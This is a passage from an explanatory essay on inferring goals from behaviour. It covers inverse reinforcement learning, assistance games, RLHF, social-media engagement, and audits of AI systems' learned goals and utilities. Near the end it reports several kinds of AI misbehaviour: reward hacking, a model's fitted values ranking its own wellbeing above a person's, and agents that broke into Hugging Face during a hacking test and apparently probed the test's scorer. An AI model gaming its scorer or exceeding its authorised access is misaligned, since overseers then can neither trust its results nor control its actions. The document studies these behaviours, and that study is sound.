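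More modest methods assume a particular form of irrationality and estimate its size. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and others, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the immediate future. These methods work to the extent that the people observed err in the assumed way.

An observer who assumes the wrong kind of error can badly misjudge an agent's desires. In the first model of Andy's supper, biting into hot meat was worth 13.75 less to him than blowing on it. Suppose that impatience makes him bite too early at three suppers in ten, which he regrets every time, and that he blows on the meat at the other seven. An observer who assumes noisy-rational choice with β = 1 will conclude that the two actions differ in value by only log(7/3), or 0.85, and that Andy hardly minds a burnt tongue. Under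 the observer's model, a single early bite is about 280,000 times as probable if the difference is 0.85 as it is if the difference is 13.75. Random slips average out over many suppers, but impatience always pushes the estimate the same way, so each further supper makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

### When the agent is mistaken about the world

Behaviour that looks like bad planning is sometimes good planning based on a false belief. Suppose the Andy who likes cool meat and has no feelings about blowing sits down by the open window without noticing it. He goes on blowing 60 per cent of the time, as he did in the kitchen. The observer knows about the window and assumes that Andy does too. Since blowing seems to gain Andy nothing there, the observer credits him with a liking for it worth log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When the observer combines this with the suppers in the kitchen,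 he calculates Andy's liking for cool meat as only 0.22 instead of 0.43. The second environment has removed the ambiguity but produced an error, because the proof assumes that the agent knows how each environment works.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, try to recover such false beliefs. They assume that a person chooses noisily but sensibly according to his own idea of what each action will do, which they call his internal dynamics. Their method has two stages:

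1. The person performs several tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. The program looks for the internal dynamics under which his actions would have been most probable.
2. He then performs a task whose purpose the program doesn't know. It uses the recovered dynamics to interpret his actions.

The beliefs can be recovered because the rewards in the first stage are known, as they were in the study of tennis players who wanted to win. One known task is usually not enough, because if someone always steers towards the same target, everything he does fits the belief that every action will take him there. Using several tasks with different targets rules out that solution. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the search to beliefs in which each action has an effect that some action really could have, as when a person has confused two buttons. In simulations, this made the recovered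 beliefs more accurate when the simulated person's beliefs were not too far from the truth.

Reddy and colleagues then simulated people navigating a grid with a badly mistaken idea of the controls. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that these people understood the controls, failed to learn their rewards, but the same algorithm succeeded when it used the recovered beliefs. A method that tried to learn the rewards and the dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than recovering the beliefs first and then learning the rewards. They connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that it is hard to infer a person's rationality and rewards together.

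In a test with people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the different tasks. The participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would have made the forces smaller.

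The program then helped them play. Whenever a participant pressed a button, it worked out where he expected the craft to go next and fired whichever thruster would really take it there. Participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with these averages:

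| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows suggest that the help worked as Reddy and colleagues intended. Participants felt throughout that the game responded to their buttons, and the small difference in that row was not significant. The change was in whether the craft went where they wanted.

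The study is weaker evidence that the program had found the participants' actual beliefs. Nobody could check the recovered beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues infer their accuracy from how well the help worked. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and participants who received it switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18. A slower craft may be easier to land whatever the pilot believes about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but find it too hard to calculate with, and so plan with a simpler version. The distinction doesn't matter if the program only has to land the craft, but a flying instructor would need it to decide whether to explain gravity or recommend more practice.

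### When the observer is mistaken about the world

The observer may also lack a relevant fact. In *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, Uchiyama (2026) gives the example of someone posting a letter in front of an observer who has never heard of a postal service. Seeing the person push an envelope through the slot of a metal box and leave, the observer might guess that the person wants to be rid of the envelope or thinks the box is a bin. Such guesses about beliefs and desires are all wrong because the observer doesn't know what happens to things put in the box.

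Uchiyama proposes that when no plausible state of mind explains an action, people look instead for hidden facts about the environment. They can't confirm such a guess by thinking harder about the person, so they have to experiment, for instance by posting something themselves. Uchiyama calls this ability "theory of environment" and suggests that it helps explain why humans invent so many new skills. A quicker response is to copy the action as if it were a goal in itself. A child who learned to blow on food this way would be acting like the Andy in the first row of the table, who likes blowing, whatever the real Andy wanted.

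Uchiyama proposes this without experimental evidence, and the proposal is hard to apply in practice. An action that no listed goal explains well, like Andy's bite into scalding meat, may point to a hidden fact, a goal missing from the list, a false belief or a mistake. Uchiyama gives a reason to consider the environment when explanations in terms of the mind run out, but no rule for deciding when they have. An observer willing to assume enough odd desires would never reach that point, since he could always conclude that the stranger simply enjoys putting envelopes into boxes.

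It can be hard to tell which things have desires at all. IRL normally starts with a record that identifies the agent and lists its actions. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) ask how a program could manage with unlabelled observations, in which any movement might be an action or just an event. They ask, for example, whether an apple wanted to fall off the table. Their idea comes from the psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. A program that is itself a trained agent could treat something as an agent if a modified version of its own decision-making predicts how that thing moves.

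One experiment tested this on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. One agent had learned to collect three pieces of food, and another had learned to reach the lower-left edge. The observing program started as a copy of the food collector and watched the other agent, along with a decoy that moved at random. It had no information about which of the two was the agent or what either was doing. At each step, it estimated how an agent like itself would value the result of each possible action, turned those values into probabilities with the softmax formula, and predicted what the grid would look like next. It then adjusted itself to improve its predictions, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original food collector.

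Kuhn and colleagues judged the result by having the program play the edge game itself. Over five runs, its average performance after 35 episodes was far better than a random walk and close to that of the agent it had watched. To do this, it must have learned more from the agent's movements than from the decoy's, and replaced the food collector's values with ones that favoured the edge.

The test was small, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a starting agent very similar to the one it had to understand. They haven't tried scenes with several real agents or with parts hidden from view. A random walk is also easy to tell from an agent because it doesn't head anywhere. The falling apple would be harder, because it always takes the shortest path to the floor, as an efficient agent would if it wanted to be there. An observer who considered "reach the floor" a possible goal would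 find that it fitted the apple's behaviour perfectly.

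## Learning human values from human behaviour

So far, the observer has only had to work out what Andy wants. A machine that is supposed to help him must also decide what to do about it. If we used IRL to recover Andy's reward function and installed it in the machine, the machine would seek cool meat for itself and compete with him for it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) also point out that a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but people don't need the robot to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives the robot a fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Learning that the person wants coffee changes the robot's plans but not its objective.

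A reward function written by hand, rather than learned from human behaviour, is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Another flaw in using ordinary IRL to teach machines is that it assumes the person does the task as efficiently as he would alone, and an efficient demonstration often teaches the machine poorly. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long.

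### A game in which only one player knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat helping as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function contains a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks the starting state and θ. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is.
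2. On each turn, both players see the state and choose an action.
3. Both score R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The state changes and the next turn begins.

Since the players share one reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. To follow its policy from that pair, the robot needs to know only the current state and its own probabilities for θ.

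These probabilities can give the robot a reason to ask questions, which it would never have if it kept only its most probable guess. Suppose a kitchen robot has seen Andy blow on his meat once and has reached the probabilities calculated earlier: 0.84 that he wants to eat soon, 0.08 that he wants to eat later, and 0.08 that he wants to see the steam move. It could put the meat on a cold plate. Suppose this is worth 10 to Andy if he wants to eat soon and −10 if he doesn't. Moving the meat at once is then worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6.8 on average. If the robot asks first, the interruption is worth −1 to Andy, but the robot moves the meat only if he wants it to, so asking is worth 0.84 × 10 − 1 = 7.4 on average. If a mistake were worth −5 instead of −10, moving the meat at once would be worth 7.6, and the robot shouldn't ask.

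It is less obvious how the human should play the game. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 items of one type or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she will make whatever is worth most to her.

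| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| What the robot concludes | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | θ is 0.5 |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the better choice for someone working alone, but it leads the robot to overestimate how much she prefers staples. Making one of each instead lowers the reward from her own turn by 0.02 and raises the reward from the robot's by 4.10. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her should therefore sometimes do the task less well than she could.

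Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person first steered the robot, which then applied maximum-entropy IRL to the demonstration. In one illustration, a demonstrator who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot behaved much better after teaching demonstrations. These worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error, since flawless behaviour would fit many different reward functions.

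An algorithm played the human in these tests, and real people may not teach as well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. Teaching can also mislead a robot that doesn't recognise it as teaching. If Andy blew on his meat fifteen times to show a robot what he wanted, and the robot assumed he was just eating supper, it would wrongly conclude that he liked steam.

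The method also required a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their version also doesn't require the human to be rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

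### Building a house with an assistant

Researchers now often call such problems assistance games. For years they could solve only toy versions with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant place and break blocks in a space 11 by 10 by 10 blocks in size, and only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Both gain a point for each correct action by either of them and lose a point for each incorrect one.

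A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. It then uses these estimates to search through possible sequences of actions and pick a promising one.

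Laidlaw and colleagues tried replacing the shared reward with one that counted only the assistant's own correct blocks, which made learning easier for the standard algorithm. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

To train an assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated person for it to practise with. A simulated person that chose nearly the best action, with some randomness, finished 96 per cent of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. It also predicted real people's next actions very poorly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but finished only 17 per cent. The researchers settled on a combination of imitation and planning, which finished 44 per cent. Noisy-rational choice, the usual assumption in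 IRL, therefore described people badly in this task, at least in the form the researchers tried.

They compared the resulting assistant with two others. One predicted the person's next action and took it if it was confident enough, like a program that autocompletes code. The other began the same way and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. With the simulated person, the results were as follows:

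| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying orders: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed compared with building alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero broke the rest.

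These results show that a machine can help real people with a goal it has to infer from their actions. But the participants had a complete blueprint, which people seldom have for goals such as a career or a good conversation. Because of the blueprint, the participants knew exactly what they wanted, and the researchers could score each block as right or wrong during training.

### Learning from comparisons

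The makers of chatbots mostly use a different method. They can't easily write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number r. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

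This is noisy-rational choice with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

Suppose people compare three answers to "How can I cool a hot supper?" They prefer "use a cold plate" to "blow on it" 75 per cent of the time, so its reward must be higher by log(75/25) = 1.10. They prefer "blow on it" to "wait" 60 per cent of the time, a difference of log(60/40) = 0.41. The formula then predicts that they will prefer the plate to waiting 82 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared those two. A neural network can also score answers that no one has compared with anything. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

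Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, relate RLHF to IRL by describing writing an answer as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and the result of each action is perfectly predictable. Only the reward function is missing, so researchers have to recover it from human data. They classify RLHF as preference-based reinforcement learning, while IRL in the strict sense uses records of behaviour. But both learn a reward function from what people do. In RLHF, people choose between answers, and they needn't be able to write either answer themselves.

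This makes the inference simpler than it was for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. A rater makes a single choice with both options in front of her, so the observer doesn't need to account for planning or beliefs about the roads, as he would with a driver. But a driver has to drive the route he chooses, whereas a rater usually isn't affected by the answer she picks.

Sun and van der Schaar's survey covers other ways of training language models. Developers can train the model to imitate human-written answers. In direct preference optimisation, they fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, they can often use a rule to check whether the answer is right. Reward models matter most for the many tasks without such a check.

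Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled, so RLHF may reward answers that only seem helpful. Raters also usually compare single replies, which gives the model little reason to ask a clarifying question that would help later in the conversation. They propose training chatbots with an assistance game, in which one language model would play a person with a task and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge. This is so far only a proposal. Their Minecraft experiment didn't include RLHF, because raters would struggle to say whether a single step left is better than a step up.

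Another difficulty is that combining different people's choices can hide how strongly each person feels. Suppose six out of ten raters mildly prefer a recipe with peanuts, and the other four are allergic to them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the peanut recipe a reward that is higher by log(6/4) = 0.41, the same as if one unsure person had chosen it six times out of ten. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling comparisons like this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that uses the order in which people rank the options but not the strength of their preferences.

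### What people engage with and what they say they want

Raters know they are giving an opinion, but social media companies mostly learn from people who are just using the site. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, share, reply to or linger over, and show more of those. This approach treats engagement as a sign of what the user wants to see, much as motivational inference treats Andy's breath as a sign that he wants cooler meat.

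Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter users want the tweets that its algorithm selects for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

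The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people may have asked for an angry feed. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations. All the differences were statistically significant.

| What the participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
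| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about the other political side | −0.17 |
| How the reader felt about his own side | +0.08 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a feed of recent tweets. Yet participants rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall, and they liked its political tweets less. Someone who inferred their desires from their engagement would have concluded that they wanted more of the political tweets they said they didn't want.

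If people regularly stop to read things that infuriate them, an algorithm that counts engagement will show them more, as if they wanted it. An observer who concludes that Andy doesn't mind a burnt tongue, when he is just impatient, makes the same type of error.

But what people say isn't a perfect guide either. Economists have often trusted choices over statements, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each participant by the participant's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The experiment can't show what a feed based on stated preferences would look like in practice, because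 there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and the algorithm had selected half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer study suggests that some types of engagement are much better evidence than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, in the autumn of 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each person's stated values and the values in various sets of posts. For posts from accounts that people followed, the average was 0.30. For what the algorithm promoted from among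 those posts, it was −0.15. They then looked at the users' own engagement:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more such posts, which they then reply to as well.

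Epstein and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, and the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the 961 acts of engagement they collected from 149 people, which would be about 65 replies. A repeat of the study again found that the algorithm suited Republicans better, but this time its correlation with their values was slightly positive. The distinction is still useful for learning values from behaviour. A reply is good evidence that someone wanted to reply, but whether they also wanted to see the post depends on why they replied, which counting replies can't show.

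### Should machines aim at preferences at all?

Interpreting engagement better would give a more accurate account of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even an accurate account would be the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a list of preferences leaves the reasons out.

Suppose Andy gives his daughter the cool slice of meat and keeps the hot one. A reward function can record this by assigning a higher number to her having the cool slice. But he may have done it because she is small and could burn her mouth, or because she had the hot slice yesterday and it was her turn for the cool one. An adult guest who had the hot slice last time would have a claim to the cool one under the second reason but not the first. A machine that learned only the numbers would have no basis for deciding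 whether to give the guest the cool slice.

A reward function also has to rank every pair of options or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where he is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may prefer neither option without being indifferent, because if he were indifferent, a small improvement to one would be enough to decide the matter, and it isn't. An observer who assumed that people choose noisily but rationally, and who saw half of such people stay and half leave, would conclude that they valued the two lives equally.

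An ordinary reward function depends on the present state and action, so it can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise unless a programmer includes the promise in the state. People's preferences also change over time. Some changes come from learning more, but a person may also take up an art to come to appreciate it, or stop wanting things that an oppressive society has put out of reach. In the last two cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the later preferences are better informed than the earlier ones, so it isn't clear which a machine should serve.

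They propose that machines should instead meet standards suited to their role. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants. If he faces a hard choice between two countries, it helps him understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind his requests, and may refuse to help him harm someone else.

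Some researchers think RLHF already learns something like a standard for replies, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters typically answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions, or whether it is harmless. A rater may find a reply dull and still judge that it follows the instructions. Her choices are evidence about that standard, and a reward model trained on them doesn't recover what she wants from life.

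A defender of preference-based methods can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a reward function is adequate for limited tasks, like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. For larger tasks, the defender can reply that clicks are only one type of evidence. Researchers have extended the noisy-rational model of choice to comparisons, spoken sentences, and reward functions that people write down. The model assigns each of these a probability given what the person wants, so an observer can combine them using Bayes' rule.

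When Andy blew on his meat despite the cold plate next to him, his action favoured the steam explanation by about 1.7 to 1. Suppose he then says he wants the meat cooler, and he is nine times as likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. Together, the action and the remark favour the cool-meat explanation by 5.3 to 1. A correction can be even more informative, as when a Minecraft player broke one block and AssistanceZero inferred the height of the whole wall. Milli and colleagues likewise recommend combining surveys with engagement instead of replacing one with the other.

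The theorem about irrational planners implies that an observer needs a model of how people speak, correct and choose, however much evidence it has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought too hard to apply in full. An observer who assumed this would give more weight to a long-considered decision than to a pause while scrolling, so even a rough version of the assumption might have helped with the political tweets.

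The defender can also aim at informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if he knew more. John wants to eat the hamburger in front of him, but he wouldn't if he knew it was spoiled, so a helpful machine should take it away or warn him. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander program did something similar by carrying out what players expected their buttons to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept aiming at informed preferences as a partial solution.

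A person's values can change for reasons other than learning. A machine that maximises his present preferences may influence how they develop, perhaps towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A machine that aims to satisfy his future preferences has to choose which future to bring about. Better evidence about what he wants now won't settle that choice, and the argument for aligning machines with standards instead of preferences is strongest here. But the standards also need a source, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. The methods they suggest for finding out also rely on human judgements.

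Developers who agreed with them could keep collecting comparisons and fitting reward models. They would ask raters whether a reply was what a good assistant would give, and wouldn't treat the resulting score as a measure of what is good for the user's life as a whole. Their assistant would still have to learn what each user wants, because it can't help Andy with his supper without knowing whether he wants the meat cooler.

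## Inferring the goals of AI systems from what they do

A developer who trains a chatbot on human comparisons knows which reward model the training used, but the chatbot may still have learned a goal the developer didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did. People outside the company usually can't inspect the reward model. Both therefore have to infer the chatbot's goals from its behaviour.

### Reconstructing a training objective

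Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could do this in a case where they knew the answer. They took two language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Using reinforcement learning, they trained both to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour:

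1. Pair a non-toxic answer from the trained model with a toxic answer that the original model gave to the same prompt.
2. Convert each answer into the list of numbers that the original model computes internally when it reads the text.
3. Define the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers.
4. Adjust the weights so that the trained model's answers get higher rewards than the original model's, with an extra penalty for any pair in the wrong order.

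The recovered reward correctly classified 84.15 per cent of 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the original reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original classifier, so they did not reproduce all of its mistakes, as a perfect reconstruction would have.

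Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the models from the start with the recovered rewards. The table shows how likely the resulting models were to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| With the original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| With the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
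| With a reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the original. The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward hardly made it less toxic.

Many different rewards fitted about equally well. Of the 60 reward functions saved, one after each round of fitting, eight had F1 scores above 0.80. Some of these eight gave toxic sentences large negative rewards, while others gave harmless sentences large positive ones. Part of this difference may be just an added constant, which doesn't matter. But the size of the gap between the rewards for toxic and harmless text would matter to anyone who combined the recovered reward with another, such as a reward for helpfulness.

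Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their task. That helps someone who needs a reward for training a new model, but an auditor wants to know what the existing model learned.

The researchers also knew to look for toxicity. They sorted the answers by it, so the reward they recovered was bound to be about toxicity. If the training had also taught the model to flatter people, they probably would not have detected it from these pairs. For a model with an unknown objective, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture "the property of interest", which requires the auditor to guess the property first.

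Later work deals with the ambiguity more directly. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report better results than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of task. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL, so an auditor can tell from a wide spread of probable rewards that the behaviour fits several different ones. *IR³* (2026) looks for reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend, as the vacuum robot did when it dumped its dirt. It divides the recovered reward into features and tries to find the ones responsible for the hacking.

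### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) study which outcomes a language model prefers rather than trying to reconstruct its training objective. They describe two outcomes to the model and tell it to pick the one it prefers by answering "A" or "B". Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They put such questions to 23 models, repeating each one and presenting the options in both orders.

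They then fit a utility to each outcome. The utility varies from one answer to the next according to a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Suppose that a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. The Bradley-Terry formula describes much the same pattern using a slightly different curve.

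If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

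Some of the apparent values are alarming. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives saved or lost in each country and fitted the curve a × log(number) + b to the utilities. Setting the curves for two countries equal gives an exchange rate between them. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

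These exchange rates are very sensitive to the slope of the curve, a. Suppose two countries' curves both have a slope of 0.5 and differ in height by 1.15, about a fifth of the usual range of utilities. The exchange rate is then exp(1.15 ÷ 0.5), or about 10 to 1. If both slopes were 0.25, the same difference would give about 100 to 1. A low slope means the number of lives hardly affects the model's answers, so a modest preference between countries can look enormous when converted into lives.

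### Do the choices depend on how the question is put?

When a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, its choice often depended on their order. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always giving the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They support this by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict new choices much better.

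This is good evidence for averaging, but an even split could also mean the model has no settled preference, like the person torn between two countries. An experimenter can check for this by improving one option slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which one option changes in steps while the other stays fixed.

Other researchers have found that models' answers to questionnaires are fragile. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether surveys of cultural values measure a property of the model or of the survey, and reported significant limitations in the method. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) lists studies in which answers changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the format of the reply.

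Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for such effects. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* acknowledges this result but argues that the setting in which people use a model can still change its preferences.

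A prompt can greatly change the preferences a model expresses. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, that it was a particular politician and then asked the usual questions. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The model might still have preferences of its own, as an actor does, and its answers without a role might reveal them. But people often give chatbots a role, and preferences measured without one may then poorly predict what the chatbot will do.

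Newer models also make coherent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, for outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

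The earlier work showed signs of such a gap. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict a large minority of the answers.

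*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more favourable. It tests whether models' choices satisfy the conditions economists require of a utility function, and finds broad support for treating models as agents with stable preferences. The two 2026 papers may be compatible. Choosing between "A" and "B" takes a model no effort, so it could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest. How hard people will work for something is a better sign of how much they want it than a choice that takes no effort.

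A record of what AI agents do over a long task can therefore be more informative, particularly if it includes their reasoning. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning, and judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, although the obvious thing to gain was access to answer keys. METR cautions that it had to delegate much of this analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

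### Measuring whether a system has a goal

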